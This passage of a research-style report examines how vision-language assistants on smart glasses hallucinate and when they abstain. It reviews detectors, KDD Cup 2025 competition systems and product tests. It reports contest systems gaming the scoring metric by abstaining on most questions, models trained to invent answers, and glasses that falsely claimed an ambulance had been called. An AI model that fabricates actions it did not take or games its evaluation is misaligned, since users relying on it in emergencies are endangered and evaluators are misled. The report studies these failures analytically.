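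Other rewards produced more extreme behaviour. When trained with TrustAlign, a rival method, Qwen3 4B recognised missing evidence in 96.6% of the HotpotQA cases but handled only 11.5% of the answerable questions correctly. When trained with ARENA, another rival, it handled 90.5% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised missing evidence only 38.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, so the model learned to make up an answer. They trained each model only once, and their own method requires examples in which people have marked the key evidence.

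*CalibraRL* tested TruthRL and its own method without images, and GRACE was also tested without them. GRACE's approach would not catch a search for the wrong brand of soup, because the retrieved pages can fully answer the rewritten question. To catch the error, the model would also have to learn to compare the pages with the photograph. Teams in the CRAG-MM competition did train models to abstain from answering questions about photographs.

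### Checking whether the answers agree

A separate detector can also determine when to withhold an answer, without retraining the model. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times, on the theory that its answers will be consistent unless it is guessing.

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, apply this idea to pictures. Their system works as follows:

1. The model gives one answer with little randomness, which serves as its main answer.
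2. It then answers several more times with greater randomness, using the original picture.
3. It answers the same number of times using distorted versions of the picture.
4. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Syracuse" and "Syracuse University" count as the same.
5. The system calculates how much the answers disagree.

One of its scores is simply the share of answers to the original picture that differ from the main answer. Another is semantic entropy,

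−Σ s log s

where s is the share of the answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If eight name Syracuse and two name Northern Iowa, it is about 0.50, and if five universities get two answers each, it is about 1.61. (This example counts all answers equally, but HEDGE weights them by their probability.) A third score, VASE, gives more weight to answers that are more common with the original picture than with the distorted ones, since those answers depend on what the picture shows.

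Gautam and colleagues tested three VLMs on medical images and found that VASE was the most reliable of these scores. It worked best with about 10 to 15 answers to the original picture and the same number to distorted versions. Producing more than 20 answers per question would take a lot of computation for smart glasses and might keep the wearer waiting.

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't detect an error it makes every time. If it always mistakes the blue box of Sprite Zero for Pepsi, its answers will agree. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that this type of check worked badly on exam pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times and abstained if no answer had a majority. It abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 49.0%. On the study's combined measure of the two, this was slightly worse than abstaining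 at random. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues reduced wrong answers, but they used it on text questions, which have no picture for a model to misread every time.

### Reading the model's internal states

Other detectors use the numbers inside the model while it processes the picture and question. HALP, for example, uses probes to predict whether a model will hallucinate before it writes a word. Vo and colleagues used similar probes to predict the cause of an error. This is much faster than generating 20 answers, but outsiders can't do it with the leading commercial models.

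Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct statement. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A typical detector with an AUROC of 80% could catch 70% of wrong answers while also flagging 25% of right ones. If GPT-5 with web search had withheld the answers that such a detector flagged on CRAG-MM, its wrong answers would have fallen from 30.5% to about 9%, and its right answers from 62.7% to about 47%. Its truthfulness score would have risen from 32 to about 38.

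Those numbers rest on the assumption that the detector works as well in use as in testing. Chen, Yang and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) that this assumption can fail badly. They tested seven detectors, none of them a trained probe, on captions that six open VLMs wrote for 5,000 photographs. Five detectors used internal states, and two used only the probabilities of the output words.

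The researchers compared these detectors with a rule based only on how far into the caption an object appears. Invented objects tend to come later, perhaps because a model that has mentioned a table and plates then adds a fork. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models.

| Detector | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Best detector using internal states | 81.3 |
| Position in the caption, divided by the caption's length | 80.5 |
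| Position in the caption | 79.7 |
| Worst detector using internal states | 73.2 |
| Better detector using output probabilities | 71.9 |

A simple word count thus did nearly as well as the best detector. To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recalculated its risk score. They then repeated the test, replacing the sentences with neutral ones to keep the object at about the same position. For the two detectors that measure the model's attention, position alone explained 93% and 98% of the drop in risk scores. For two others it explained 20% and 67%, and the fifth did not depend on position.

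When a prompt led to hallucinations earlier in the caption, the detectors that relied on position did little better than chance. A reply to a wearer may be a single name or date, so its position in the text carries almost no information. These detectors would probably do badly on such replies, though the study tested only objects in captions.

Combining detectors helped somewhat. Adding the two detectors based on output probabilities to a group of stronger ones improved another standard detection score by a relative 7.6%. But even a detector that responds to the picture might miss a false date for a correctly identified castle, because nothing in the photograph contradicts the date.

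## How well did complete systems built against the problem do?

Most of the methods described so far deal with one part of the problem, such as cropping the photograph, deciding when to search or detecting a likely error. Teams combined these methods into complete systems for the 2025 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest that Meta ran that year on CRAG-MM. It drew over 900 people in more than 250 teams, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Award-winning tech enhances information retrieval in wearable AI devices* (2025).

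Wang and colleagues report that the winning system scored 28 points higher on truthfulness than a basic system built on the same model. The winner gave fewer correct answers than the basic system, but it gave far fewer wrong ones because it abstained on 61.2% of the questions.

### Three months and one small model

The competition had three tasks. In the first, systems answered single questions with only image search to help them. In the second, they could also search web pages. The third consisted of conversations in which they could use both search tools. Meta supplied the same tools to every team, though not every team used them.

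Meta's *CRAG - MM Challenge Official Rules* required each system to run on a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory and no internet connection. Teams generally built on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which fits on that processor. The rules also allowed the 90-billion-parameter version, but only a compressed copy would fit. Systems had 10 seconds for each answer, and one late answer disqualified the whole entry. In the final phase, Meta shrank the first-person photographs to 960 by 1,280 pixels, about a tenth of the 12 megapixels that most camera glasses capture.

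A language model graded entries for the public leaderboard with the usual scores of 1, 0 and −1. People then graded the leading entries, reading each reply in full, and could give half a point for a useful answer with a minor, harmless error.

### Climbing the leaderboard by not answering

The basic system, with both search tools, scored −8.6%, lower than the 0% a program would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

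In Meta's *Important Update on Missing/Refusal Rate*, the organisers said that many top systems were abstaining on close to 90% of the questions, which was "clearly unintended even if encouraged by the evaluation metric". They announced a limit on abstentions but kept the figure secret so that teams would not tune their systems to it. Entrants objected that human graders would assess only the top ten, and that nobody could get into the top ten without abstaining that often.

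The organisers later advised teams to nominate a second entry if their best one abstained too much, for example on more than 80% of the questions in the second and third tasks (Meta, *Submission Selection Deadline*, 2025). In the end, they did not disqualify any leading team for abstaining.

The table compares the top six teams' leaderboard scores, listed in *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with the final human scores from Meta. All are truthfulness scores in percent.

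| Task | Team | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Dianping-Trust-Safety | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| Image search | DB3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Image search | CRUISE | Outside the top six | 6.7 |
| Image and web search | Team_NVIDIA | 7.5 | 23.3 |
| Image and web search | DB3 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Image and web search | AcroYAMALEX | 5.7 | 21.4 |
| Conversations | DB3 | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| Conversations | BlackPearl | 17.5 | 30.9 |
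| Conversations | Dianping-Trust-Safety | 12.1 | 29.7 |

The human scores are much higher, partly because the automatic judge was strict. Xia, Chen and colleagues say in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) that the judge marked many right answers as wrong. Each such correction raises the score by two points per 100 questions.

Stricter grading can't explain the whole difference. Team_NVIDIA's leaderboard entry for the web search task attempted only 22.6% of the questions, so it could have scored at most 22.6%. The team's score from human graders was 23.3%, so they probably graded a different entry that answered more often.

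Systems scored lower on harder questions. Meta gave separate prizes by question type, and the winning scores were 15.9% for simple questions, 10.3% for reasoning, 5.9% for multi-hop questions and 3.3% for comparison and aggregation. The strongest teams may have done better, since teams that placed in the top three of a task could not win the prizes for complex questions.

### CRUISE: answer twice, then check

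CRUISE, a team from the University of New South Wales, came third in the image search task. Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters decides whether the question needs outside information and whether it concerns something current, such as today's price. If the question needs no outside information, the system skips the search.
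2. The main model writes a one-sentence description of the photograph that focuses on what the question is about.
3. The system searches with the photograph, or with the question and the description if web search is available.
4. A ranking program scores each retrieved paragraph from 0 to 1, and the system keeps up to three that pass a cutoff.
5. The main model answers the question twice, once with those paragraphs and once without them.
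6. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
7. It then checks the answer as a whole, splits the question into smaller ones, checks those too and gives a confidence score. The prompt requires a score of 0 if the answer depends on outside facts that are in neither the photograph nor the retrieved text.
8. The system gives the answer only if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or 1.0 if it has no retrieved text. It also abstains on current questions when the search results are weak.

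The cutoff for paragraphs adapts to each question:

cutoff = max(0.1, median − 1.5 × MAD)

Here the median is the middle value of the ten highest scores, and the MAD is the median distance of those scores from that value. If the median is 0.40 and the MAD is 0.10, the cutoff is 0.25.

The team tested the image search version on its own computers. The table gives the results in percentages.

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
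|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 25.0 | 15.4 | 59.6 | −34.6 |
| Llama with simple search | 27.9 | 9.6 | 62.5 | −34.6 |
| Full system | 14.4 | 82.7 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Full system without the confidence check | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Full system without either check | 3.8 | 95.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

These percentages all fit a test of 104 questions. If so, simple search gave 29 right answers and 65 wrong ones, while the full system gave 15 right and 3 wrong. The drop in wrong answers is far too large to be chance, but a test that small gives only rough estimates of the rates.

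In the last two rows, removing a check raised abstentions from 83% to 95%. This is hard to explain because the final rule can only withhold answers, so removing a check should make the system answer more often. Chen and colleagues say the confidence check made the system less cautious, but their published rule requires both agreement and high confidence. The reduced versions must have differed in some other way, so the comparison doesn't show how much each check contributed.

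The same 11-billion-parameter model wrote the two answers and checked them, because the permitted processor could not hold a second vision-language model. It may therefore make the same mistake in both answers and then approve it.

### DB3: better searches and training to refuse

DB3, a team from Peking University and Huawei, came first in the conversation task and second in the other two. It also won the $5,000 prize for first-person photographs, scoring 21.0% on them across all three tasks.

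The team's system first sorts each question by subject, and it chose the correct subject 91% of the time in the team's tests. It sends mathematics questions to a set of calculation tools. It searches the text attached to the image collection for questions about plants, and the web for most other subjects. A ranking program then selects passages, and several trained versions of Llama produce answers that the system combines.

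Before searching the web, the system rewrites the question to name the thing in the photograph. Xia and colleagues estimated how many questions the system could answer with different rewriting methods.

| Search query | Potentially answerable (%) |
|---|---|
| Original question | About 33 |
| Llama's rewrite | About 40 |
| Rewrite by Llama after training | About 44 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | About 46 |
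| GPT-4o's rewrite with the right answer supplied | About 60 |

The method in the final row needs the right answer, which a real system doesn't have. Xia and colleagues included it to show how much knowing the name of the thing in the photograph would help, since the right answer usually contains that name. It probably overstates the benefit, because the prompt also asked for possible answer terms in the query, so some searches may have contained the fact they were meant to find.

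Names were still a serious obstacle. GPT-4o extracted the right name for 40% of the questions and Llama for 20%. Training Llama on rewrites that contained the right names helped no more than training it on ordinary rewrites, probably because a small model can't learn to name thousands of cars and plants from a few examples.

The team also tried to filter out wrong matches from the image search by asking a model whether the matched picture showed the same thing as the photograph. Using GPT-4o for this check improved the final results by 10%. A version of Llama the team trained for the check improved them by only 2%, and the team ran out of time to add it to the final system.

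To control false answers, DB3 first found out which questions its system usually got wrong. It then trained Llama in three ways:

- It gave the model examples in which the correct reply to those questions was "I don't know".
- It gave the model pairs of replies and trained it to prefer the better one. An abstention was better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one.
- It rewarded the model's replies with the same scoring that TruthRL uses.

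Xia and colleagues don't give separate results for these methods, so it is unclear how much each one helped. They report that combining many trained versions produced large gains in their own tests that disappeared on Meta's server. They had tried so many combinations that they selected ones that happened to suit their test questions. The final entry used a simpler combination.

### BlackPearl: teaching abstention, then cutting back

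BlackPearl, a team from the Chinese company Meituan, published the clearest breakdown of what each part contributed. Its system for the web search and conversation tasks has three steps. Llama writes several search queries, and the system keeps the results of whichever query returned the most. Llama then lists the useful results in order, or returns an empty list if none are useful. Finally, it answers using up to ten of them. The team trained one model to do all three jobs because its software could not load a separate add-on for each.

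To make training examples for the last step, the team had Llama answer each question and used GPT-4o mini to compare the reply with the reference answer. They replaced wrong replies with "I don't know" and kept correct ones in Llama's own wording, so that the model did not also have to learn a new writing style.

The table shows how the leaderboard score for conversations changed as Zhang and colleagues added each part.

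| Change | Truthfulness (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to answer from search results | 7.0 | – |
| Adding "I don't know" examples | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| Searching with several queries | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Ranking the results | 15.1 | 0.3 |
| Using fewer "I don't know" examples | 17.6 | 2.5 |

Changes to the "I don't know" examples produced 8.7 of the 10.6 points gained. The two search improvements added only 1.8 points, although they might have added more if the team had made them first. The last row shows that the model had become too cautious, since it scored higher after training on fewer "I don't know" examples.

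For the image search task, the team used GPT-4o mini to write up to ten wordings of each answer that Llama got right, and trained on all of them. They again replaced the wrong answers with "I don't know". Image search raised the score from 1% to 2%, and the additional training examples raised it to 4.3%. The team added the new wordings and the abstentions together, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

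### Sixty-five probes and no search

A team from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo reports coming fifth overall with a much simpler system that uses no search (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025, *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*). The system lets Llama answer from memory, then uses probes to decide whether to pass the answer on.

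The researchers recorded the model's internal states while it answered the validation questions, and averaged them over the words of each answer. They trained a separate probe on each layer and on each attention head, which is one of the units that copy information between positions. Each probe estimates the probability that the answer is right. The team kept the 65 best probes, 7 for layers and 58 for attention heads. The system averages their estimates and gives the answer only if

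(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆₅) / 65 > 0.65

The table gives the results for single questions, in percentages.

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 20.7 | 5.8 | 73.5 | −52.8 |
| With layer probes | 9.9 | 81.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| With attention-head probes | 8.1 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| With both | 8.2 | 87.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The probes withheld 94% of wrong answers, but also 60% of right ones. The score rose by 56.4 points, but answering no questions at all would have raised it by 52.8.

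Nakamizo and colleagues chose the probes and the 0.65 threshold using the same questions that produced these results, which would normally make the figures too optimistic. But the system also scored 3.6% on Meta's private questions, so the probes seem to work on new photographs. Two simpler filters scored below 0%, which is worse than never answering. One used the probabilities of the words in the answer, and the other asked the model whether the question was answerable.

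### What web search added

The system with no search is a useful comparison for the others. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers on the automatic leaderboards. CRUISE was not in the top six.

| Team | Image search: right / wrong | Image and web search: right / wrong | Conversations: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB3 | 12.6 / 7.3 | 21.8 / 9.4 | 31.9 / 14.7 |
| BlackPearl | 7.3 / 3.0 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 26.9 / 9.4 |
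| Probes, no search | 8.8 / 5.2 | 8.8 / 5.3 | 13.8 / 3.5 |

The probe system got almost identical results in the first two tasks, which suggests that their questions were equally hard. DB3's improvement from the first task to the second probably came from web search. DB3 gave 9.2 more right answers per 100 questions in the second task and only 2.1 more wrong ones. Web search also increased wrong answers in the basic systems tested by Wang and colleagues, but training DB3 to abstain seems to have limited its increase.

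Image search added much less. With image search alone, DB3's truthfulness score was just 1.7 points higher than that of the probe system.

### How much of the 28-point gain is real?

The table shows the results that Wang and colleagues give for the winning team, in percentages. Both systems use Llama 3.2 11B.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
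| Basic, single questions | 35.3 | 20.8 | 43.9 | −8.6 | 55.4 |
| Winner, single questions | 29.3 | 61.2 | 9.6 | 19.7 | 24.7 |
| Basic, conversations | 46.6 | 11.0 | 42.4 | 8.8 | 47.6 |
| Winner, conversations | 44.4 | 40.2 | 15.4 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

On single questions, accuracy among attempted answers rose from about 45% to 75%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by six points. The truthfulness score rose by 28.3 points. A system that never answered would have gained 8.6 points, 19.7 fewer.

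The winning system must have chosen well which questions to skip, given better answers, or both, because skipping more questions would not have been enough by itself. If the basic system had skipped questions at random until it attempted as few as the winner, it would have got about 17% right and 22% wrong, for a score of about −4%.

The winner probably both withheld wrong answers and correctly answered some questions that the basic system got wrong, as better search queries would allow. To match the winner by filtering alone, a detector would have to keep 83% of the basic system's right answers and withhold 78% of its wrong ones. Under standard statistical assumptions, that requires an AUROC of about 89%. The same calculation gives about 82% for the 65 probes.

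One weakness of the comparison is that the basic system answered the public test questions, while the winner answered the private ones, which include two subject areas missing from the public set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but believe the trend still holds. The winner may also have received the smaller photographs from the final phase.

It is also unclear whether people or a model graded the winner's answers. Wang and colleagues don't name the team, and 19.7% doesn't match any of the top scores for single questions on the automatic or human lists. DB3's score in the web search task was 9.7 points higher with human grading. If people graded the winner and a model graded the basic system, more lenient grading could account for a large part of the gain.

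The baseline matters too, because it varied between tests by more than the 28-point gain. Llama 3.2 11B without search scored −16.9% in Wang and colleagues' tests, −34.6% in CRUISE's and −52.8% in the Tokyo team's. Differences in prompts, questions and judges probably explain this range.

The conversation results are more convincing because the basic system scored above 0%, so never answering would have lowered its score. The winner cut wrong answers from 42.4% of turns to 15.4% and gave only slightly fewer correct ones. But 65.9% of its conversations still ended early, compared with 63.7% for the basic system, because two abstentions in a row end a conversation just as two wrong answers do.

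### Which system would be more useful?

The answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, the winner is better than the basic system when

29.3 − 9.6c > 35.3 − 43.9c, which means c > 0.17

The winner is therefore the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one. The harm could be that small in a game, or for a user who checks every answer, but this is unlikely for most questions people ask their glasses.

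Larger models are harder to beat. The table shows the points each system would earn per 100 questions at different penalties.

| System | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Llama system | 35.3 | −8.6 | −52.5 | −96.4 |
| Competition winner | 29.3 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with simple search | 48.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 62.7 | 32.2 | 1.7 | −28.8 |
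| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.05, and GPT-5 Mini scores best from there to about 2.55. The winning system leads only between 2.55 and 3.05, and above that it is better not to answer. The larger models have an advantage unrelated to the teams' methods, because the rules did not allow teams to use models of that size. Nobody seems to have published results for the same methods applied to a leading commercial model, a combination that could have both broad knowledge and better judgement about when to abstain.

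Abstentions also carry no penalty in the table, although a wearer who keeps hearing "I don't know" wastes time asking. If each abstention lost a quarter of a point and each wrong answer lost a full point, the winner would earn 4.4 points per 100 questions, compared with 23.0 for GPT-5 Mini and 30.5 for GPT-5.

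## What happens when people use these systems on smart glasses?

The competition teams received finished photographs and written questions. A product also has to hear the question, take the picture, process it, choose a model or tool and speak the answer, and a mistake at any of these steps can lead to a false reply. Few people have published end-to-end tests of working products, and most of those tests are small.

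### Six products read a printed page

DXOMARK's *AI-Powered SmartGlasses* describes a test of how well six products read text aloud from paper. Two were Meta's Ray-Ban models, the Gen. 2 and the Display, and the others came from Rokid, HTC, RayNeo and Quark. DXOMARK is a commercial testing firm that offers manufacturers its smart glasses benchmark and engineering recommendations.

The testers used the same printed chart for every product, placed 40 cm away. They lit it at 1,000 lux to imitate bright daylight, 300 lux for an ordinary room and 20 lux for low light. They asked each product for all the text exactly as it appeared and ended the prompt with "Do not add, correct, or guess any information." Where a product offered several AI assistants, they picked one and used it throughout.

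The Rokid glasses scored highest at all three light levels. The glasses generally did worse in low light and with smaller print. Glasses running the same AI model sometimes got different results, so the camera and image processing must have made a difference. DXOMARK suggests that Rokid sharpens its pictures heavily, which makes letters easier for the model to recognise but makes ordinary photographs look unnatural.

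DXOMARK lists hallucinations among the things it measures, but it has published no hallucination rate or scores from this test. It also doesn't explain how it counts a word that the glasses invented or silently corrected. A system that guesses a blurred word from its context will appear to have read it whenever the guess is right. A few nonsense words on the chart would show whether a system was reading or guessing, but DXOMARK doesn't say whether it included any. The test is therefore better evidence that hardware matters than that any particular product hallucinates least.

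### What people rated as a good answer

In *VueBuds*, Kim, Fawwaz and colleagues (2026) put small black-and-white cameras into a pair of wireless earbuds, which sent pictures to Qwen2.5-VL 7B running on a nearby computer. They compared its answers with those from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. With either device, the wearer looks at something, asks about it aloud and hears a reply.

The study had 90 participants, 74 of whom took part online. They rated both systems' answers to 17 visual questions, which involved tasks such as reading book titles, translating, counting objects, estimating calories and giving advice about a plant. Each participant saw a photograph of the scene and both written answers, without knowing which system had produced which, and scored each answer from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

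The overall scores were almost identical, but that depended on which questions were asked. The earbuds did much better on one translation question (4.1 against 2.8) and much worse on one counting question (1.7 against 4.5). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Questions included | VueBuds | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| All except the counting question | 3.43 | 3.25 |
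| All except the translation question | 3.28 | 3.35 |

These scores measure how good an answer seemed to the raters, not whether it was true. The raters could count the objects in a photograph, but few could have checked a calorie estimate by looking at one, so a confident false figure may have scored well.

In their comments, participants said they wanted accurate, direct answers that did what they asked and sounded like ordinary conversation. They also preferred an answer that expressed uncertainty to one that was confidently wrong. These preferences can conflict, because a warning about uncertainty makes an answer less direct. The study didn't compare the same answers with and without a warning, so it doesn't show which preference matters more to people.

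The other 16 participants wore the earbuds in kitchens, offices and living rooms and asked about things they were holding. Over 130 trials, the system named objects correctly 82.5% of the time, and scored 94.3% for reading book titles and authors and 83.8% for translating Korean. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker result for objects to the lack of colour and to glare from metal utensils.

This is much better than GPT-5 with web search did on CRAG-MM, but the tasks were easier. The participants held up the object, which showed the system what "this" meant, and none of the three tasks required looking up a fact about it. The same earbuds would probably do far worse if someone asked for an author's latest book.

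### An ambulance that nobody had called

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) found a much more dangerous kind of false answer. According to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), in September and October AP tested products sold in the Netherlands. On 19 November it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use.

Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), which carries the text of the regulator's press release, reports that AP tested two of the six products at length in staged situations where people's safety was at stake. In one, a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone. One pair of glasses replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had contacted the emergency services. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points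 out that a user who believed this might not call 112, the emergency number.

The glasses reported an action that had not happened. A photograph of a person on the floor cannot show whether someone has called for help, so a sharper camera or a better image search would not have prevented the error. The press release gives no cause. One possibility is that the system produced "an ambulance is on its way" because it is a likely sentence in a conversation about resuscitation, where emergency operators say it to callers. A system could guard against this by recording the calls it places and blocking any statement about a call that isn't in the record.

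The glasses also made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting warnings about extreme weather. AP's press release doesn't describe these errors, so it is unclear whether the glasses misread the words or drew the wrong conclusion from them. In another test, one pair gave dating advice to an adult who had expressed interest in a minor, which is a failure of judgement rather than a factual error.

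AP advises against buying the glasses partly because of other problems, including recording lights that are easy to cover and security flaws that could let a stranger operate the camera. The regulator did not name the brands, so owners can't find out whether their glasses were among those that failed.

### When the user cannot look and check

AP says that camera glasses can be valuable to people with low vision or difficulty reading, and that reliability is especially important for them. A sighted wearer who hears the wrong name for a medicine can check the box, but a blind wearer may have asked because they couldn't read it. They also may not know that the photograph was blurred or that a thumb covered half the label.

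Sighted wearers have the greatest advantage over blind wearers in catching errors about what is in front of the camera, because they can check those by looking, whereas they can't see that a date is wrong.

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about errors in AI tools that describe pictures and read text. The participants had run into errors with complicated page layouts, languages other than the main ones and objects from particular cultures. They checked answers by experimenting with the tool, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing results from different devices.

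Each of these checks has limits. In Garg and colleagues' study, models gave the wrong names for the blurred can of kidney beans, and touch would not have exposed the mistake because soup and chili also come in cans. A second app may catch the mistake, but not if it runs the same model on an equally blurred picture. A sighted helper could probably identify the can, but many people use these tools to avoid asking for help.

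People can also believe a false description that conflicts with what they already know. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, found that blind people trusted automatic captions a great deal. When a caption didn't fit the message around it, they tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two. They were more likely to suspect the caption when its wording stressed that it might be wrong. Those captions were much cruder than today's, but the result suggests that the wording of a warning about possible errors affects whether people heed it.

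### What changes when the answer is spoken

Long warnings slow down spoken answers. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the name "Mucinex" takes less than half a second, while "It looks like Mucinex, but part of the name is cut off, so check the box before you take any" takes about eight seconds. A listener who has heard the warning before can't skip it as a reader could, and has to interrupt it or wait for it to finish.

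A hedge can be as short as one word, however, as in "Probably Mucinex." It is harder to reserve "probably" for the less certain answers, because models often report high confidence in false ones. If the glasses say "probably" before every answer, wearers will soon ignore it.

Speech also makes it harder to check where an answer came from. A screen can show a link and the picture that an image search matched, so a sighted wearer could notice that the system had found the wrong item. A spoken web address is almost useless, so the wearer has to take out a phone to check the source. Participants in the VueBuds study liked the earbuds partly because they didn't have to take out a phone. One said that asking a question aloud while running or cycling was much easier than stopping to take a photograph. People who are running or cycling probably check few answers, although the study didn't measure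 this.

The demand for speed affects which questions get a search at all. Jin, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *JOVE-ICE*, describe a system for AI glasses that sorts each request before answering it:

1. The glasses recognise six fixed commands, such as "volume up", without sending anything elsewhere.
2. The paired phone checks the words of other requests against a list of commands, such as taking a photograph or setting an alarm.
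3. Programs in the cloud classify whatever is left. They decide whether it is a command, whether it needs a picture, and whether it is simple or complex.
4. A simple question that needs a picture goes to a VLM with no external tools. A complex one goes to a model that can search.

On public tests, this reduced the average wait for the first part of an answer by about 13% compared with a common design that sends requests straight to the cloud. Jin and colleagues report that quality was maintained.

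The sorting programs are weak on rare things because they use only the words of the question and have no access to the photograph. "Who wrote this book?" has the same words whether the wearer is holding a bestseller or a privately printed village history. If the system classifies the question as simple, the model has to answer from the cover and what it learned in training, even for the village history, where it most needs a search.

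A second photograph takes even longer than a search. The VueBuds prototype needed 2.95 seconds from the end of a question to the start of the model's answer. If it first asked the wearer to move closer, it would have to speak the request, wait and process a new picture, which could easily bring the total to ten seconds. The prototype couldn't do this anyway, because it treated every question separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users therefore couldn't clarify a request, and propose supporting longer conversations in future.

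It is worth waiting ten seconds for the right name if you are blind and holding a medicine box, but someone walking past a statue may prefer a quick guess. A single time limit for answers will suit one of these people badly, so it would make sense to allow more time for questions about medicine, food or safety.

### How often wearers hear something false

No maker seems to publish how often its glasses give customers false answers. Meta's CRAG-MM and WearVQA papers report results for models and experimental systems, not for the assistant customers use on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. DXOMARK includes a hallucination rate in the benchmark it offers to manufacturers, so some companies may have figures they haven't released.

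The frequency of hallucinations in everyday use depends on what people ask, so a benchmark's error rate isn't enough to estimate it. Jin and colleagues collected requests from people who wore three models of JOVE glasses, and kept 428 after removing invalid ones and duplicates. More than 30% were commands to the device, such as calling a contact or opening an app. Commands probably make up a larger share of everyday requests, because a repeated command counts only once after duplicates are removed. One of the three models has no camera, so the collection is also weak evidence of how often people with camera glasses ask about what they see.

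Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests are for a fact about something in view, and the system answers 30% of those falsely. The wearer then hears six such false answers per 100 requests. If only five of the 100 requests are of this kind, the number falls to 1.5. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which figure is closer to actual use. People may also stop asking the kinds of questions that their glasses answer badly, which would reduce false answers without improving the product.

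The Dutch tests can't fill this gap. AP chose situations where a failure would be dangerous, and its press release doesn't give the number of attempts. The repeated claim about the ambulance shows that a product on sale can make this error, but not how often.

Small studies can easily miss rare errors. The VueBuds study had 130 trials. If a product answered that many questions without a dangerous false answer, its true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 2.3%, or one in 43, at the 95% confidence level. To measure rarer errors, a maker would have to draw a large random sample of real questions, with the users' permission, and have people check the answers against both the photographs and the facts. The sample would also need enough questions from blind users to report their results separately, because their photographs and reasons for asking differ from those of other wearers.
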